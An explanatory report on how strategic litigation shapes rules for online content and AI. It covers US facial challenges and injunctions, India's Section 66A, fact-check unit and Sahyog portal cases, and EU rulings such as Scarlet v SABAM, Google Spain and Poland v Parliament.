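# How lawsuits shape AI rules, and what internet content regulation in India, the EU and the US shows about it

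## How can a lawsuit change a rule for everyone?

Strategic litigation is the practice of bringing or defending a court case in order to change a rule or practice beyond the dispute itself. For example, a shop might sue to overturn a Sunday-trading law so that it can open on Sundays. If it wins, every other shop can open too. Some scholars trace strategic litigation to late eighteenth-century England, where opponents of slavery took their cause to court, and others trace it to the United States of the 1960s (Cebulak, Morvillo and Salomon, 2024, *Strategic Litigation in EU Law*). Litigants in India, the European Union and the United States have repeatedly used it to try to change the rules for online content, and they are now doing the same with the rules for artificial intelligence (AI).

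"Strategic litigation" has no agreed legal definition. In *Conceptualising strategic litigation*, van der Pas (2021) collected descriptions from the websites of twenty campaigning organisations and from the top search results in three databases. Almost a third gave no clear definition, and van der Pas drew a test from the rest. A case is strategic when someone takes or threatens legal action, aims at change beyond the individual case or interest, and makes tactical choices to achieve it, such as which court to approach or which argument to save for a better case. In "regular" litigation, the parties want to win for themselves and the lawyers want to win for their clients. A regular case can become strategic on appeal, once an organisation sees its potential and takes it up. A case does not count as strategic if nobody planned its wider effect before the judgment, however large that effect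 is.

Scholars disagree about whether a company's lawsuit to protect its profits counts as strategic litigation. Cebulak and colleagues object that European researchers tend to reserve the term for progressive causes, and they propose to include any legal action with a broader social, political or economic aim, whoever brings it. An industry association that challenges a regulation has a private interest, but every firm in the sector shares it. The wider definition suits internet rules better because platforms and their associations often sue over them. But it depends on the litigants' intentions, which are hard to observe. When the three scholars counted cases at the EU's top court, they had to rely on outward signs, such as the presence of a non-governmental organisation (NGO), and they conceded that classifying the cases properly would require interviewing the applicants and their lawyers.

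*EU Law in the Era of Digitisation*, by Fahey, Terpan and Zahn, introduces a January 2025 special issue of the *Nordic Journal of European Law* on why interest groups in the EU choose to sue over digital rules and why they win or lose. It offers two explanations. The legal explanation is that privacy campaigners win because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives data protection constitutional status. The political explanation is that results depend on how powerful the actors are, though NGOs can make up for limited resources by joining forces.

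### The feedback loop

Legislators usually respond to a judgment, and somebody may then sue over their response. This cycle, called the feedback loop, has five steps, which a hypothetical law can illustrate.

1. Rule: a state legislature requires chatbot operators to block "misleading" answers about public officials within a day of a complaint, or pay a fine.
2. Challenge: a trade association of chatbot companies sues before the law takes effect. It argues that nobody can tell what "misleading" covers, so operators will block truthful criticism to be safe.
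3. Interim order: the judge thinks the association will probably win and forbids the state to collect fines until the case ends.
4. Judgment: two years later the court strikes down the blocking duty as a violation of free speech, but upholds a separate section that makes operators publish their complaint figures.
5. Response: the legislature passes a new law that covers only false statements about when and where to vote. Anyone who objects to the new version can sue again.

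Real cases skip steps or stall between them. If the judge refuses the interim order, the law can operate for years before a court decides whether it is valid. After the ruling, a ministry may redraft its regulations, a regulator may quietly stop enforcing a clause, or no one may respond at all. Cebulak and colleagues point out that a national court in the EU can sidestep a ruling from the Court of Justice, and that a government can refuse to comply.

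### What a suit can do to a rule

Most directly, a court can hold that a law conflicts with a constitution or some other higher law, and officials can then no longer enforce it. Often the court invalidates only part of the law. Judges can also keep the whole text and narrow its meaning, by choosing the one reading of an ambiguous phrase that makes it valid. *Facial Challenges, Saving Constructions, and Statutory Severability*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, stresses the difference between this "saving construction", which is interpretation, and severance, in which judges have already found a provision invalid and remove it. The result can be much the same for people who must obey the law, but after a narrow reading the old words stay in the statute, so somebody who reads only the statute will misjudge what it requires.

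Many suits over new technology ask a judge to decide whether an old law covers something new, rather than challenging a rule. The answer becomes a precedent, a ruling that later courts must follow or usually do. For *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, Fraser and Stardust (2025) interviewed twenty Australian litigators, advocates and scholars about cases over automated decisions, and took the term "retrofitting" for this work from one of them. Their more promising example is a suit by Australia's consumer regulator against the travel website Trivago, in which a 2020 judgment applied the ordinary law on misleading conduct to the company's claims about its ranking algorithm. A precedent can also make the law less clear. In their view, the 2018 *Pintarich* decision, on automated communications from the Australian tax office, produced more confusion than clarity about the legal status of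 automated government decisions.

A lawsuit can have effects even without a ruling on the law. In the United States, each side in a civil case can demand the other's internal documents during a stage called discovery. Once emails or test results enter the public record, legislators and journalists can use them regardless of who wins. In the EU, people sue EU institutions for refusing to release documents.

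A defendant may also settle and change its conduct. The Australian government settled over Robodebt, an automated scheme to recover supposed welfare overpayments, by agreeing to repay more than A$751 million and withdraw over A$1 billion in debt notices. Fraser and Stardust write that tribunal decisions, press reports, an ombudsman's report and a Senate committee report had all failed to stop the scheme, and they credit the threat of legal liability with stopping it. But the settlement set no binding precedent, so it did not change the law for later automated schemes.

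Repealing a law before judgment has the same drawback. A legislature that expects to lose can withdraw or amend its law while the case is pending, and the judge will then usually dismiss the suit because nothing remains to decide. The challengers get their change early, but no ruling stops the legislature from trying something similar later.

A lost case can leave a rule stronger than before. In 1963 Plaumann, a German importer of clementines, asked the Court of Justice to annul a decision of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The company failed because the decision did not single it out from other importers. The Court has applied that test ever since, and in *Carvalho* in 2021 used it to turn away people who argued that EU climate legislation was too weak. Vicki Sentas, a legal scholar whom Fraser and Stardust interviewed, warned of such "perverse effects", in which a suit entrenches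 an injustice it was meant to remedy. A defeat can also prompt further litigation. After the Court's *Laval* judgment restricted industrial action, Finnish unions set up specialised litigation units and regained some of what they had lost.

### Who sues

Companies and their trade associations sue governments to remove or narrow rules that bind them. NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Facebook and YouTube, brought the two suits that led to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). The suits challenged Florida and Texas laws on how platforms moderate posts. Business plaintiffs are common in Europe too, even in fields that people associate with campaigners, such as climate, where corporate actors brought more than 30 percent of European cases between 1993 and 2022. Sometimes their interests match a regulator's.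 Fahey and colleagues include a study of social media companies that challenged an Austrian platform law for breaking EU single-market principles. The European Commission also wanted the law challenged on that ground, because it was trying to prevent a patchwork of national laws.

Civil society groups, such as NGOs and consumer associations, sue governments and companies on behalf of the wider public. Cebulak and colleagues found 34 cases before the EU courts that mentioned an NGO in the sixty years to 2012, and 104 between 2012 and 2023. In *Guardians of Digital Rights*, Golunova and Tas report a steady rise in civil society suits over personal data but very few over content moderation, the decisions by which platforms remove or demote posts. EU data protection law expressly lets non-profit bodies go to court for the people whose data is at stake.

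People can sue over harm to themselves, either alone or in a class action, a single suit on behalf of many people with similar claims. Yu and Hutson (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, examined 559 US federal court opinions in which AI played a part. Excluding disputes over the use of AI in legal proceedings, individuals were the plaintiffs in 44 percent and corporations in 40 percent, while corporations were the defendants in 77 percent. Much of this is surely ordinary litigation, and corporate plaintiffs mostly fought over intellectual property. But a suit in an individual's name can also be part of a wider strategy. The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, says in *Policy in Action*, part campaign statement and part appeal for donations, that it helped launch suits against OpenAI, Character.AI and Google in the hope of setting precedents for AI in general. Lawyers also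 pick plaintiffs whose circumstances illustrate their argument, as in a climate case described by Cebulak and colleagues, which was built around a man with a neurological disease that causes paralysis when his body overheats.

When someone challenges a rule in court, the government is usually the defendant, and how it defends the rule, or whether it gives up, affects what survives of it. Governments also sue, as the Australian regulator did over Trivago. Cebulak and colleagues call a suit strategic only if it has a broader agenda, so they would not count a public body merely carrying out its mandate in court. In practice the two are hard to separate, because an agency with a small budget has good reason to choose cases that will settle the law for a whole industry.

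### American courts

In the United States, Congress makes federal law and each state makes its own, and federal law prevails where the two conflict. Federal and state laws must both comply with the federal Constitution, and judges can refuse to apply a law that violates it. The key provision for online content is the First Amendment, which forbids Congress and state governments to abridge the freedom of speech, as the Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) explains. Constitutional challenges to internet laws typically start in a federal district court, and appeals go to one of the regional courts of appeals, known as circuits. The Supreme Court hears only a few of these cases. A circuit's rulings bind only the district courts in its own region, so judges in Texas and Florida can reach opposite results on similar laws, as the two circuits did in the *Moody* cases.

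A plaintiff needs standing, which in federal court means an actual or imminent injury that the defendant causes and the court can remedy. The plaintiff also chooses how much of the law to attack. In an as-applied challenge, the plaintiff argues that the law is invalid in its own situation. In a facial challenge, it argues that the law is invalid in all its applications or, in free speech cases, that too many of its applications are unconstitutional relative to the legitimate ones. A plaintiff bringing a facial challenge must still show standing (Idleman, 2023, *Facial v. As-Applied Challenges*), but its argument need not depend on its own facts.

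A successful facial challenge reaches much further, but the Supreme Court has deliberately made such challenges "hard to win". In *Moody*, the parties had argued almost entirely about services like Facebook's News Feed, although the two laws might also cover direct messages, online marketplaces and payment services. The justices sent both cases back because no lower court had considered that full range. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing only for himself, argued that federal courts have no power to hear facial challenges because such challenges go beyond the dispute between the parties. *Facial Challenges, Remedies, and the Judicial Power* (2025) rejects that argument. If a majority accepted Thomas's view, a challenger could still win its own case, but everyone else would have to rely on the precedent or sue for themselves.

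Because a case can last for years, challengers usually ask at the start for a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks a rule or an official action while the case continues. The judge considers how likely the challenger is to win, whether delay would do irreparable harm, and what fairness and the public interest favour. Judges can act quickly, as when a federal judge blocked the Department of Defense from labelling the AI developer Anthropic a supply chain risk (Wilf-Townsend, 2026, *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*). The Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Trump v. CASA* generally limited federal injunctions to what the plaintiffs themselves need. A trade association is therefore a useful plaintiff, because an order in its favour can cover all its members.

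### Indian and European courts

In India, the Supreme Court and the High Courts below it, each of which serves one or more states or territories, can strike down laws and government regulations that violate the Constitution. A person can petition a High Court, or go straight to the Supreme Court over a fundamental right. Supreme Court rulings bind every other court in the country. Indian judges have also loosened standing, the rules on who can sue, through public interest litigation (PIL). Van der Pas describes PIL as a legal category that lets a member of the public bring a case for people who have suffered a legal wrong and cannot reach a court themselves. American lawyers, by contrast, have argued for decades about whose causes deserve the label "public interest".

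The EU has two courts in Luxembourg, the General Court and, above it, the Court of Justice. A company can ask the General Court to annul a Commission decision addressed to it. Anyone who challenges a general EU law must usually pass the *Plaumann* test by showing that the law affects them differently from everyone else, though challenging certain non-legislative acts is somewhat easier. Campaigners almost always fail the test, but the Court has often let companies' challenges to climate legislation proceed at least in part. Losing is also expensive. Frontex, the EU's border agency, sought more than €23,700 in legal fees from a journalist who had sued for access to documents and lost.

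Most challengers therefore start in a national court and try to persuade the judge to make a preliminary reference, a question to the Court of Justice about what EU law means or whether an EU act is valid. The judge pauses the case until the answer arrives, then applies it. Courts in every member state must follow the same interpretation, so a dispute between two parties in one country can change the rule throughout the EU.

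Many lawsuits over online content concern a safe harbour, a legal protection for intermediaries (services that carry or host other people's content) against liability for what their users post. The protection usually has conditions, for instance that the service remove illegal material once it learns of it or once a court or official orders it to. Injured people sue to show that a platform has lost the protection or never had it. Platforms and free speech groups sue over the conditions, because a small change in them can alter what millions of users can post. Safe harbours fit chatbots poorly, since the company's own system writes the answer.

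## What have lawsuits done to India's rules on online content and deepfakes?

India's Constitution guarantees citizens free speech in Article 19(1)(a), and Article 19(2) lists the grounds on which the state may restrict it. In 1950 the government lost two cases, *Romesh Thappar* and *Brij Bhushan*, in which the Supreme Court held that the state could restrict speech only on the few grounds then listed. Parliament responded the next year by amending the Constitution to add more grounds, including public order.

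Most disputes over online content involve three sections of the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act). Section 66A made it a crime to send offensive messages. Section 69A lets the central government order intermediaries to block content. Section 79 is the safe harbour for intermediaries, but they lose its protection under Section 79(3)(b) if they learn of unlawful material and fail to remove it. The Supreme Court ruled on all three sections in 2015. The government has since built a faster takedown system on Section 79(3)(b), and the main pending lawsuits are about whether the 2015 ruling allows it.

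### The 2015 ruling

In November 2012, Mumbai shut down after the politician Bal Thackeray died. Shaheen Dhada, a young woman from a nearby town, criticised the shutdown on Facebook, and her friend Rinu Srinivasan liked the post. Police arrested them both. Earlier that year, police in West Bengal had arrested a professor, Ambikesh Mahapatra, for forwarding a cartoon that mocked the state's chief minister. Section 66A carried up to three years in prison for messages that were "grossly offensive" or "menacing", or for knowingly false ones meant to cause "annoyance" or "inconvenience". Shreya Singhal, a law student who had not been arrested herself, petitioned the Supreme Court through public interest litigation, and several organisations also filed petitions.

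In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, the Court struck down all of Section 66A. Neither users nor police could tell from its wording which messages were criminal. It also covered far more speech than Article 19(2) permits, because annoying people is not among the grounds that article lists for restricting speech. The judges held that the state may restrict speech that amounts to incitement, but not mere discussion or advocacy, however unpopular.

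The Court upheld Section 69A because of the safeguards on its use, as SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights organisation, stresses in its analysis of the later case over takedowns. Officials can use the section only on a few grounds, such as national security and public order, and must follow the Blocking Rules of 2009. Under these rules, officials must give written reasons, a committee must examine each request, and the people affected should get notice where officials can identify them.

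The Court also kept Section 79(3)(b) but narrowed its meaning. Until then, anyone's complaint could arguably count as "actual knowledge" of unlawful material, so a platform had to judge each complaint itself or remove the post to be safe. The Court held that a platform must act only after a court order or a notification from the government or its agency, and only on material that falls within Article 19(2). But it did not set out a procedure for government notifications or explain how they relate to orders under Section 69A.

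### Prosecutions under a dead section

Police went on using Section 66A for years after the judgment. *Section 66A and Other Legal Zombies* (2018), by the lawyers Abhinav Sekhri and Apar Gupta, documented continuing investigations and prosecutions, and put much of the blame on the lack of a reliable system for telling police stations and trial courts that a law was no longer in force. The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), a digital rights group co-founded by Gupta, later built a tracker with data researchers, using district court records. In March 2021 it showed 745 cases still pending in 11 states. Police in those states had begun about 1,300 cases after the judgment, and the national total was presumably higher.

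The People's Union for Civil Liberties, one of the original petitioners, took the problem back to the Supreme Court. In 2019 the Court ordered that copies of the judgment be sent to every High Court and state government. That was not enough, and in October 2022 it ordered that nobody be prosecuted under Section 66A and that police register no new cases under it. Printed copies of the Act probably made the problem worse. India's attorney general told the judges in 2021 that they still included the section, with only a footnote to show that it was void.

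The ruling changed the law immediately, but the change took more than seven years and further litigation to reach police stations. Someone facing a void charge could get it dismissed, but only after finding a lawyer and going to court.

### The fact-check unit

The government replaced its old rules for intermediaries with the IT Rules, 2021, and in April 2023 it amended them to provide for an official fact-check unit. If the unit identified a post about the central government's business as "fake or false or misleading", platforms had to make reasonable efforts not to host it, or risk losing their safe harbour. Kunal Kamra, a comedian known for political satire, challenged the amendment in the Bombay High Court, as did the Editors Guild of India and other media bodies. They objected that the government would decide which claims about itself were true.

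In January 2024, Justice Gautam Patel voted to strike the amendment down and Justice Neela Gokhale voted to uphold it, so the case went to a third judge. The government set up the unit that March without waiting for the third judge's decision, and the Supreme Court suspended it a day later. In September 2024, the third judge, Justice A.S. Chandurkar, agreed with Patel that the amendment was vague, violated the Constitution and went beyond what the IT Act allows, and the High Court then struck it down.

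In practice, this suit worked far better than *Shreya Singhal*, largely because of its timing. Kamra sued before the unit existed, and the Supreme Court's interim order stopped the unit before it could do much. Police forces had not become used to applying the rule, so they had no habit to change.

### X and the Sahyog portal

The government already had another way to get posts removed. In 2024 the Ministry of Home Affairs launched Sahyog, an online portal through which central ministries, state governments and police send takedown notices to intermediaries. It too grew out of a court case, *Shabana v. Govt of NCT of Delhi* (2024), in which the Delhi High Court had noted the need to reduce delays in platforms' responses to such requests. Notices sent through Sahyog rely on Section 79(3)(b) and on Rule 3(1)(d) of the 2021 Rules, under which a platform must remove unlawful content after official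 notice. The nodal officers who send them do not have to follow the Blocking Rules.

| | Section 69A | Section 79(3)(b) with Rule 3(1)(d) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can act | The central government | Authorised officers of central and state governments, including police |
| Grounds | A short list, such as security and public order | A longer list, including defamation, decency and breach of any law |
| Procedure | Written reasons, a committee, and notice to affected people where possible | No committee or notice to the user; written reasons and a monthly review since November 2025 |
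| If the platform refuses | Its staff risk prison | It loses its safe harbour for the content |

X Corp, the American company that runs X (formerly Twitter), challenged the system in the Karnataka High Court in 2025. It asked the court to declare that only Section 69A allows officials to block content and that the portal is unlawful, and to strike down or narrow Rule 3(1)(d). It also asked the court to protect its staff from coercion over its refusal to join Sahyog, according to The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC's decision upholding Sahyog portal*.

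X argued that Section 79(3)(b) explains when a platform loses its safe harbour but does not empower officials to issue orders. It said the "notification" in *Shreya Singhal* must mean notice of a court order or of an order under Section 69A, because otherwise officials could avoid all the safeguards in the Blocking Rules by citing a different section. X said it faced a Catch-22 because it had to either remove lawful speech or risk prosecution for what its users wrote. DigiPub News India Foundation, an association of 92 digital news publishers, joined the case on X's side and argued that journalists and other creators were having their work removed without notice.

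The government replied that the number of internet users in India had almost quadrupled since *Shreya Singhal*. It also challenged the ruling itself, arguing that even American judges no longer followed *Reno v. ACLU*, a 1997 U.S. Supreme Court decision on online speech that India's Supreme Court had drawn on. And it argued that X, a foreign company without a registered office in India, had no right to free speech under the Indian Constitution.

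Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed X's petition on 24 September 2025. He called Sahyog "an instrument of public good" and held that Article 19 protects only citizens, so X could not rely on it. X had also invoked Article 14, which protects everyone from arbitrary state action, but he treated this as essentially an Article 19 claim. The same High Court had reached much the same conclusion about the company in 2023, when X challenged blocking orders made under Section 69A. In the Sahyog case, X defended the Section 69A procedure as the only lawful one.

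The holding on foreign companies follows the text of Article 19 and a long line of precedent, so X will find it hard to overturn. It affects who should sue more than whether the system is lawful. Indian citizens can still make the Article 19 argument, and SFLC.in complains that the judge never answered the claim DigiPub made on their behalf. Kamra, who is a citizen, and Haresh Jagtiani, a senior lawyer, have each filed a petition against Sahyog in Bombay.

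The judge's handling of *Shreya Singhal*, the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling, is easier to criticize. He reasoned that the ruling concerned the 2011 rules and so could not control the different 2021 rules. SFLC.in answers that Sections 69A and 79 and the Blocking Rules have not changed since 2015. This answer seems right for Section 79(3)(b), because the Supreme Court interpreted the section itself, and a ministry cannot change a statute's meaning by issuing new rules under it. The government's better argument is that the ruling mentions a government notification as an alternative to a court order. If a notification had to be a Section 69A order, the Court could easily have said so.

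The judgment also leaves the legal force of a notice unclear. The judge recorded the government's submission that only Section 69A lets it issue binding blocking directions, and he described Sahyog as an administrative channel. Yet he called Section 79 and Rule 3(1)(d) a separate mechanism for removing content and described the notices as orders. If a notice is only a warning, a platform may ignore it and defend the post in court, though few would take that risk for a user's post.

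X announced on 29 September that it would appeal, and claimed that the ruling let "millions of police officers" issue arbitrary takedown orders. That was an exaggeration, since only designated officers can send the notices, but the government soon narrowed that group. It published an amendment to Rule 3(1)(d) on 22 October 2025, which took effect on 15 November. Notices must now come from an official of at least joint secretary rank, or a director where no joint secretary is in post. Police notices must come from a specially authorised officer of at least deputy inspector general rank. Each notice must give the legal basis, explain what is unlawful and identify the exact web address, and a top civil servant must review all notices every month.

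These terms meet part of X's complaint, although X had lost its lawsuit. The ministry presented them as the result of its own review, so it is unclear whether the lawsuit prompted them. The terms still do not give the user notice or a hearing, and the monthly reviewer works for the same government that sends the notices.

### The case for fast removal

Section 69A does not cover some content that the police have good reason to want removed, such as fraud and intimate images posted without the consent of the person in them. If X were right that only Section 69A and court orders can force a removal, a woman who found such images of herself would often have to wait for a judge or hope that the platform applied its own rules. Nagaprasanna gave particular weight to online offences against women, and wrote that the content would already have done its damage by the time officials had finished the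 "rigamarole of procedure" under Section 69A.

He had evidence that X could act faster than it did. X's transparency report for August 2025 listed 31 pending grievances about child sexual exploitation and no action on any of them. An account calling itself "Supreme Court of Karnataka", a court that does not exist, stayed up until somebody mentioned it during the hearings, and X then deleted it within minutes. Before Sahyog, officials also had practical problems, such as duplicate notices and no reliable contact details for platforms, and a shared portal is a sensible way to fix those.

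These points justify quick action against some kinds of content better than they justify the whole system. The Blocking Rules already contain an emergency procedure for urgent threats to security or public order. The government also went beyond images of abuse in its argument, telling the court that its notices dealt with material "defaming the Nation", "showing the Nation in a poor state" or likely to create unrest. Some of that material might fall within Article 19(2), but a lot of ordinary political criticism also shows the nation in a poor state. SFLC.in contrasts the Indian rules with the American Take It Down Act of 2025, which the judge had cited against X. That law provides for quick removal only of non-consensual intimate images, which it defines.

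### Deepfakes and the three-hour deadline

Deepfakes, realistic images, video or audio of people that are made or altered with AI, gave the government another reason to want speed. In February 2026 it amended the IT Rules again to cover "synthetically generated information", meaning artificially created or altered audio or visual material that looks real and that people are likely to mistake for a real person or event. Routine editing is exempt. Services that let people make such material must label it clearly and, where feasible, embed data that shows where it came from. Large social networks must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer with technical tools, and label synthetic uploads.

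The same amendment cut the time for obeying a court order or government notice from 36 hours to three. The deadline applies to every kind of content, so a police notice about a news report or a joke carries the same limit as one about a fake video of a riot. When Nagaprasanna upheld the notices in September 2025, the example notice he examined gave X 36 hours, so he did not consider whether three would be reasonable.

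Some people went to court to demand more regulation. Roy reports in *Supreme Court stays Gujarat HC case on AI deepfakes* that Vikas Vijay Nair filed a public interest litigation in the Gujarat High Court, seeking a framework against AI misuse and the spread of deepfakes, particularly deepfakes of constitutional and statutory authorities. In April 2026 the court told Meta, Google, X, Reddit and the document-sharing site Scribd to respond. Celebrities who sue over deepfakes of themselves usually rely on older personality rights law, but Nair wanted new rules for everyone.

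The case, a PIL about deepfakes, soon overlapped with the dispute over Sahyog. The Gujarat court directed X to join the portal, and on 14 August X asked it to modify that direction, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026). The portal is used to remove all sorts of content, and X was still appealing in Karnataka against the ruling that it was lawful when the Gujarat court made its order.

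### The Supreme Court stops the High Court cases

Before X made that application in Gujarat, the central government had asked the Supreme Court to take over the challenges to Sahyog. On 22 July 2026 a bench led by Chief Justice Surya Kant paused four cases while it considered the request, as Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal* reports. These were the appeals by X and DigiPub in Karnataka and the petitions by Kamra and Jagtiani in Bombay. On 11 September the Bombay High Court adjourned its two cases indefinitely (Benwal (2026), *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*). By 12 September the Supreme Court had paused the Gujarat case as well, after a government lawyer pointed to the earlier pauses. It set a hearing for 5 October on the request to transfer that case.

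In the fact-check case, the Supreme Court suspended the rule while judges decided whether it was valid. This time it paused the lawsuits and left the rules in force, so officials can keep sending notices through Sahyog with a three-hour deadline. The High Courts cannot rule on the challenges until the stays end.

There are good reasons to bring the cases together, since three High Courts could easily have reached three different answers about a portal that operates nationwide. The government wants the Supreme Court to settle whether Section 79(3)(b) is constitutional, according to Hindustan Times' *SC stays pleas in HCs against Sahyog portal* (2026). But the challengers also face a risk. The solicitor general told the Karnataka court that the government was considering asking for a review of *Shreya Singhal*. Two judges decided that case, the bench that ordered the stays has three, and in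 India a larger bench can overrule a smaller one.

Another Supreme Court bench has meanwhile given Sahyog a bigger role. On 15 October 2026, in *Just Rights For Children Alliance vs S. Harish* (2026), Justices J.B. Pardiwala and K. Vinod Chandran returned to the Court's 2024 judgment on child sexual abuse material because they thought platforms had not properly complied with it. They directed the government to create a national database for removing such material across platforms, as LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Directs Union To Create National Database On Child Sexual Exploitation* (2026) reports. The database is meant to hold web addresses and hashes, digital fingerprints that let a platform recognise a known file when somebody uploads it again. The judges also discussed safeguards for the database, fines for platforms that persistently fail to comply, and a need to "move beyond" Section 79.

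The judges hoped that Sahyog could help detect and remove child abuse material, and wrote that they expected "much more" from the portal than it could yet do, according to Hindustan Times' *Sahyog Portal could detect, remove child abuse material* (2026). Fast removal is easiest to defend for this kind of content, so the order does not settle whether police may use the portal against political posts. But it makes a complete ban on Sahyog less likely, since the Court could more easily keep the portal and limit what officials may send through it. Free speech groups can also use the order in their arguments, because the judges held that access to the internet is a fundamental right of everyone, including children (Fathima and Chandrashekar, in *Supreme Court calls internet access a fundamental right for children*).

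### Takedowns in practice

Official removals have grown during the litigation. Meta restricted more than 41,000 pieces of content in India between July and December 2025, nearly three times as many as a year earlier, according to *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'* (Singh, 2026). The total does not show how many restrictions followed notices under Section 79(3)(b), or how many posts were harmful. The three-hour deadline cannot explain the rise, because it came later. Use of the Sahyog portal may have started slowly. A freedom of information request by SFLC.in found only 179 requests through the portal, sent to nine of the 66 registered intermediaries. That count dates from no later than SFLC.in's analysis of the 2025 judgment, and probably from before the recent growth in the portal's use.

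The safeguards of October 2025 may not be working everywhere. Sachin Gupta, a freelance journalist, told Singh that X had passed on two police notices about his posts, one from Saharanpur and one from Muzaffarnagar. One post showed a Hindu activist announcing that he would perform a ritual at an Islamic seminary, and the other showed pilgrims blocking a highway. Gupta said inspectors had sent both notices without the knowledge of senior officers in the two districts. If he is right, and nobody senior had authorised the notices, they broke the amended rule, since an inspector ranks well below a deputy inspector general. This is only one person's account, but the gap between the rule and what local police did resembles what happened with Section 66A.

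X received two forged takedown notices, dated 31 October and 2 November 2026, that appeared to come from a special commissioner of the Delhi Police. They cited Section 79(3)(b) and Rule 3(1)(d) (Webindia123, *Delhi HC to hear SFLC's plea challenging takedown notices*, 2026) and gave X three hours to act (Deccan Chronicle, *X Tells Delhi HC Takedown Requests in Delhi Police's Name Were Fraudulent*, 2026). The targets included the entire X accounts of IFF and SFLC.in. SFLC.in had recently posted doubts about a legal notice from a person claiming to represent the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh, a Hindu nationalist organisation.

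SFLC.in wrote to the email addresses on the notices, but its messages bounced. It also asked X and the Delhi Police whether the notices were real, but neither had confirmed it when SFLC.in sued, according to Jha's *Imposter misused Delhi Police name to get IFF, SFLC handles blocked*. On 6 November X told the Delhi High Court that it had traced the notices to an impostor through an internal investigation and had complained to the police.

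Both sides of the Sahyog dispute can cite this episode. It supports the government because a portal that admits only verified officials would make forgery harder. But the forger used the name of an officer senior enough to satisfy the October 2025 amendment, and a three-hour deadline leaves a platform little time to check. The two organisations had also argued that police cannot investigate criminal defamation without a magistrate's order, and that removing a whole account over a few posts is disproportionate. The judge closed the case without ruling on either point once X promised to leave the accounts up.

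## What have lawsuits done to the EU's rules on online content?

The EU's courts have rarely struck down an EU law on online content outright, as India's Supreme Court did with Section 66A. More often they decide what a law means or attach conditions to its use, and legislators sometimes write those rulings into their next law.

Most of the cases concern four laws. The E-Commerce Directive of 2000 gave hosting services a safe harbour, provided they removed illegal material promptly once they knew of it. It also barred member states from imposing a general duty to monitor users' content. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 controls the use of personal data. The Copyright Directive of 2019 makes sharing sites such as YouTube liable for infringing uploads unless they make their best efforts to license the works or keep them out. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 carried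 over both rules from the E-Commerce Directive and added duties that are heaviest for the largest services.

### Rulings that legislators later used

SABAM, which collects royalties for Belgian composers and authors, sued the internet provider Scarlet in 2004 because Scarlet's customers were sharing music without paying. A Brussels court ordered Scarlet to block them from exchanging SABAM's music. To obey, Scarlet would have had to inspect all its customers' traffic indefinitely and at its own cost. Scarlet appealed, and the appeal court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law allowed the order. In *Scarlet Extended v. SABAM* (2011), the Court held that it did not. Such a filter would amount to general monitoring, which the E-Commerce Directive forbade. It would also interfere too much with Scarlet's freedom to do business, with its customers' right to data protection and, because it might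 block lawful files, with their right to information.

SABAM lost a similar case against a social network, Netlog, in 2012. The ban on general monitoring came from the 2000 directive, not the Court, and is now in Article 17(8) of the Copyright Directive and Article 8 of the DSA. But the Court also relied on the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which ordinary legislation cannot override, so the judgment limits how much filtering any future EU law could require.

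Google also brought a lawsuit that set a precedent against it. In 2010 Mario Costeja González complained to Spain's data protection authority that a search for his name led to 1998 newspaper notices about the auction of his property over social security debts. The authority let the newspaper keep the notices online but told Google to remove the links, and Google challenged that decision in a Spanish court. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice held that a search engine is itself responsible for the personal data in its results. People can ask it to remove links from searches for their names if the information is inadequate, irrelevant or out of date, even if the original page is lawful. The search engine can refuse when the public has a stronger interest in finding the page, for instance if the person is a politician.

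Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure, also called the "right to be forgotten", with an exception for freedom of expression. The European Commission had proposed this right in 2012, before *Google Spain*, so that case did not create it. But Article 17 does not mention search engines, and the detailed rules on delisting still come mostly from judgments. In 2019, for example, the Court held that EU law does not require Google to delist a page worldwide.

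In Austria, Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, a leading Green politician, sued Facebook over a 2016 post that called her a corrupt oaf and her party fascist. The Austrian Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice what a judge could order Facebook to remove besides that post. The Court of Justice answered in 2019 that an order can cover identical posts by anyone. It can also cover posts with essentially the same message, as long as Facebook can find them with automated tools and does not have to judge each one itself. The court also found that EU law does not prevent such an order from applying worldwide.

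The DSA preserves this distinction between general monitoring and a search for specific content. According to recital 30 (an explanatory paragraph before the articles), the ban does not affect monitoring "in a specific case". Article 9 sets out what a removal order must contain and limits its territorial reach to what its purpose strictly requires, so legislators were more cautious about worldwide orders than the Court had been. Neither text solves the problem that automated removal software looking for an insult will also find news reports that quote it.

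In 2019, Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the provisions of the Copyright Directive that require platforms to make their best efforts to keep infringing works off their sites. Poland argued that only automatic filters could do this at scale and that they would block lawful speech before anyone saw it. In *Poland v. Parliament and Council* (2022), the Court agreed that large platforms would need filters and that filters restrict free expression. It still upheld the provisions because the directive contained safeguards, which it interpreted strictly. Platforms may not use filters that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads. Rightholders must first supply the necessary information about their works, and users must be able to complain about wrongful blocking.

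Poland therefore lost, but platforms and national legislators can no longer treat the safeguards as optional. The DSA also gives users a right to complain about removals, but the judgment is unlikely to be the reason, because negotiators reached political agreement on the DSA three days before the Court ruled.

### Why few people can challenge an EU law directly

Poland could sue because member states, unlike companies and NGOs, do not have to show that an EU law affects them. Under Article 263 of the EU's main procedural treaty, companies and NGOs can challenge an act that is not addressed to them only if it is of "direct and individual concern" to them. They do not have to show individual concern for some general rules that directly concern them and need no further implementation. But in 2013, in a case that Inuit groups brought over a ban on seal products, the Court held that this exception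 does not cover legislation. The DSA is legislation and is not addressed to any company, so a company or NGO challenging it would have to show individual concern.

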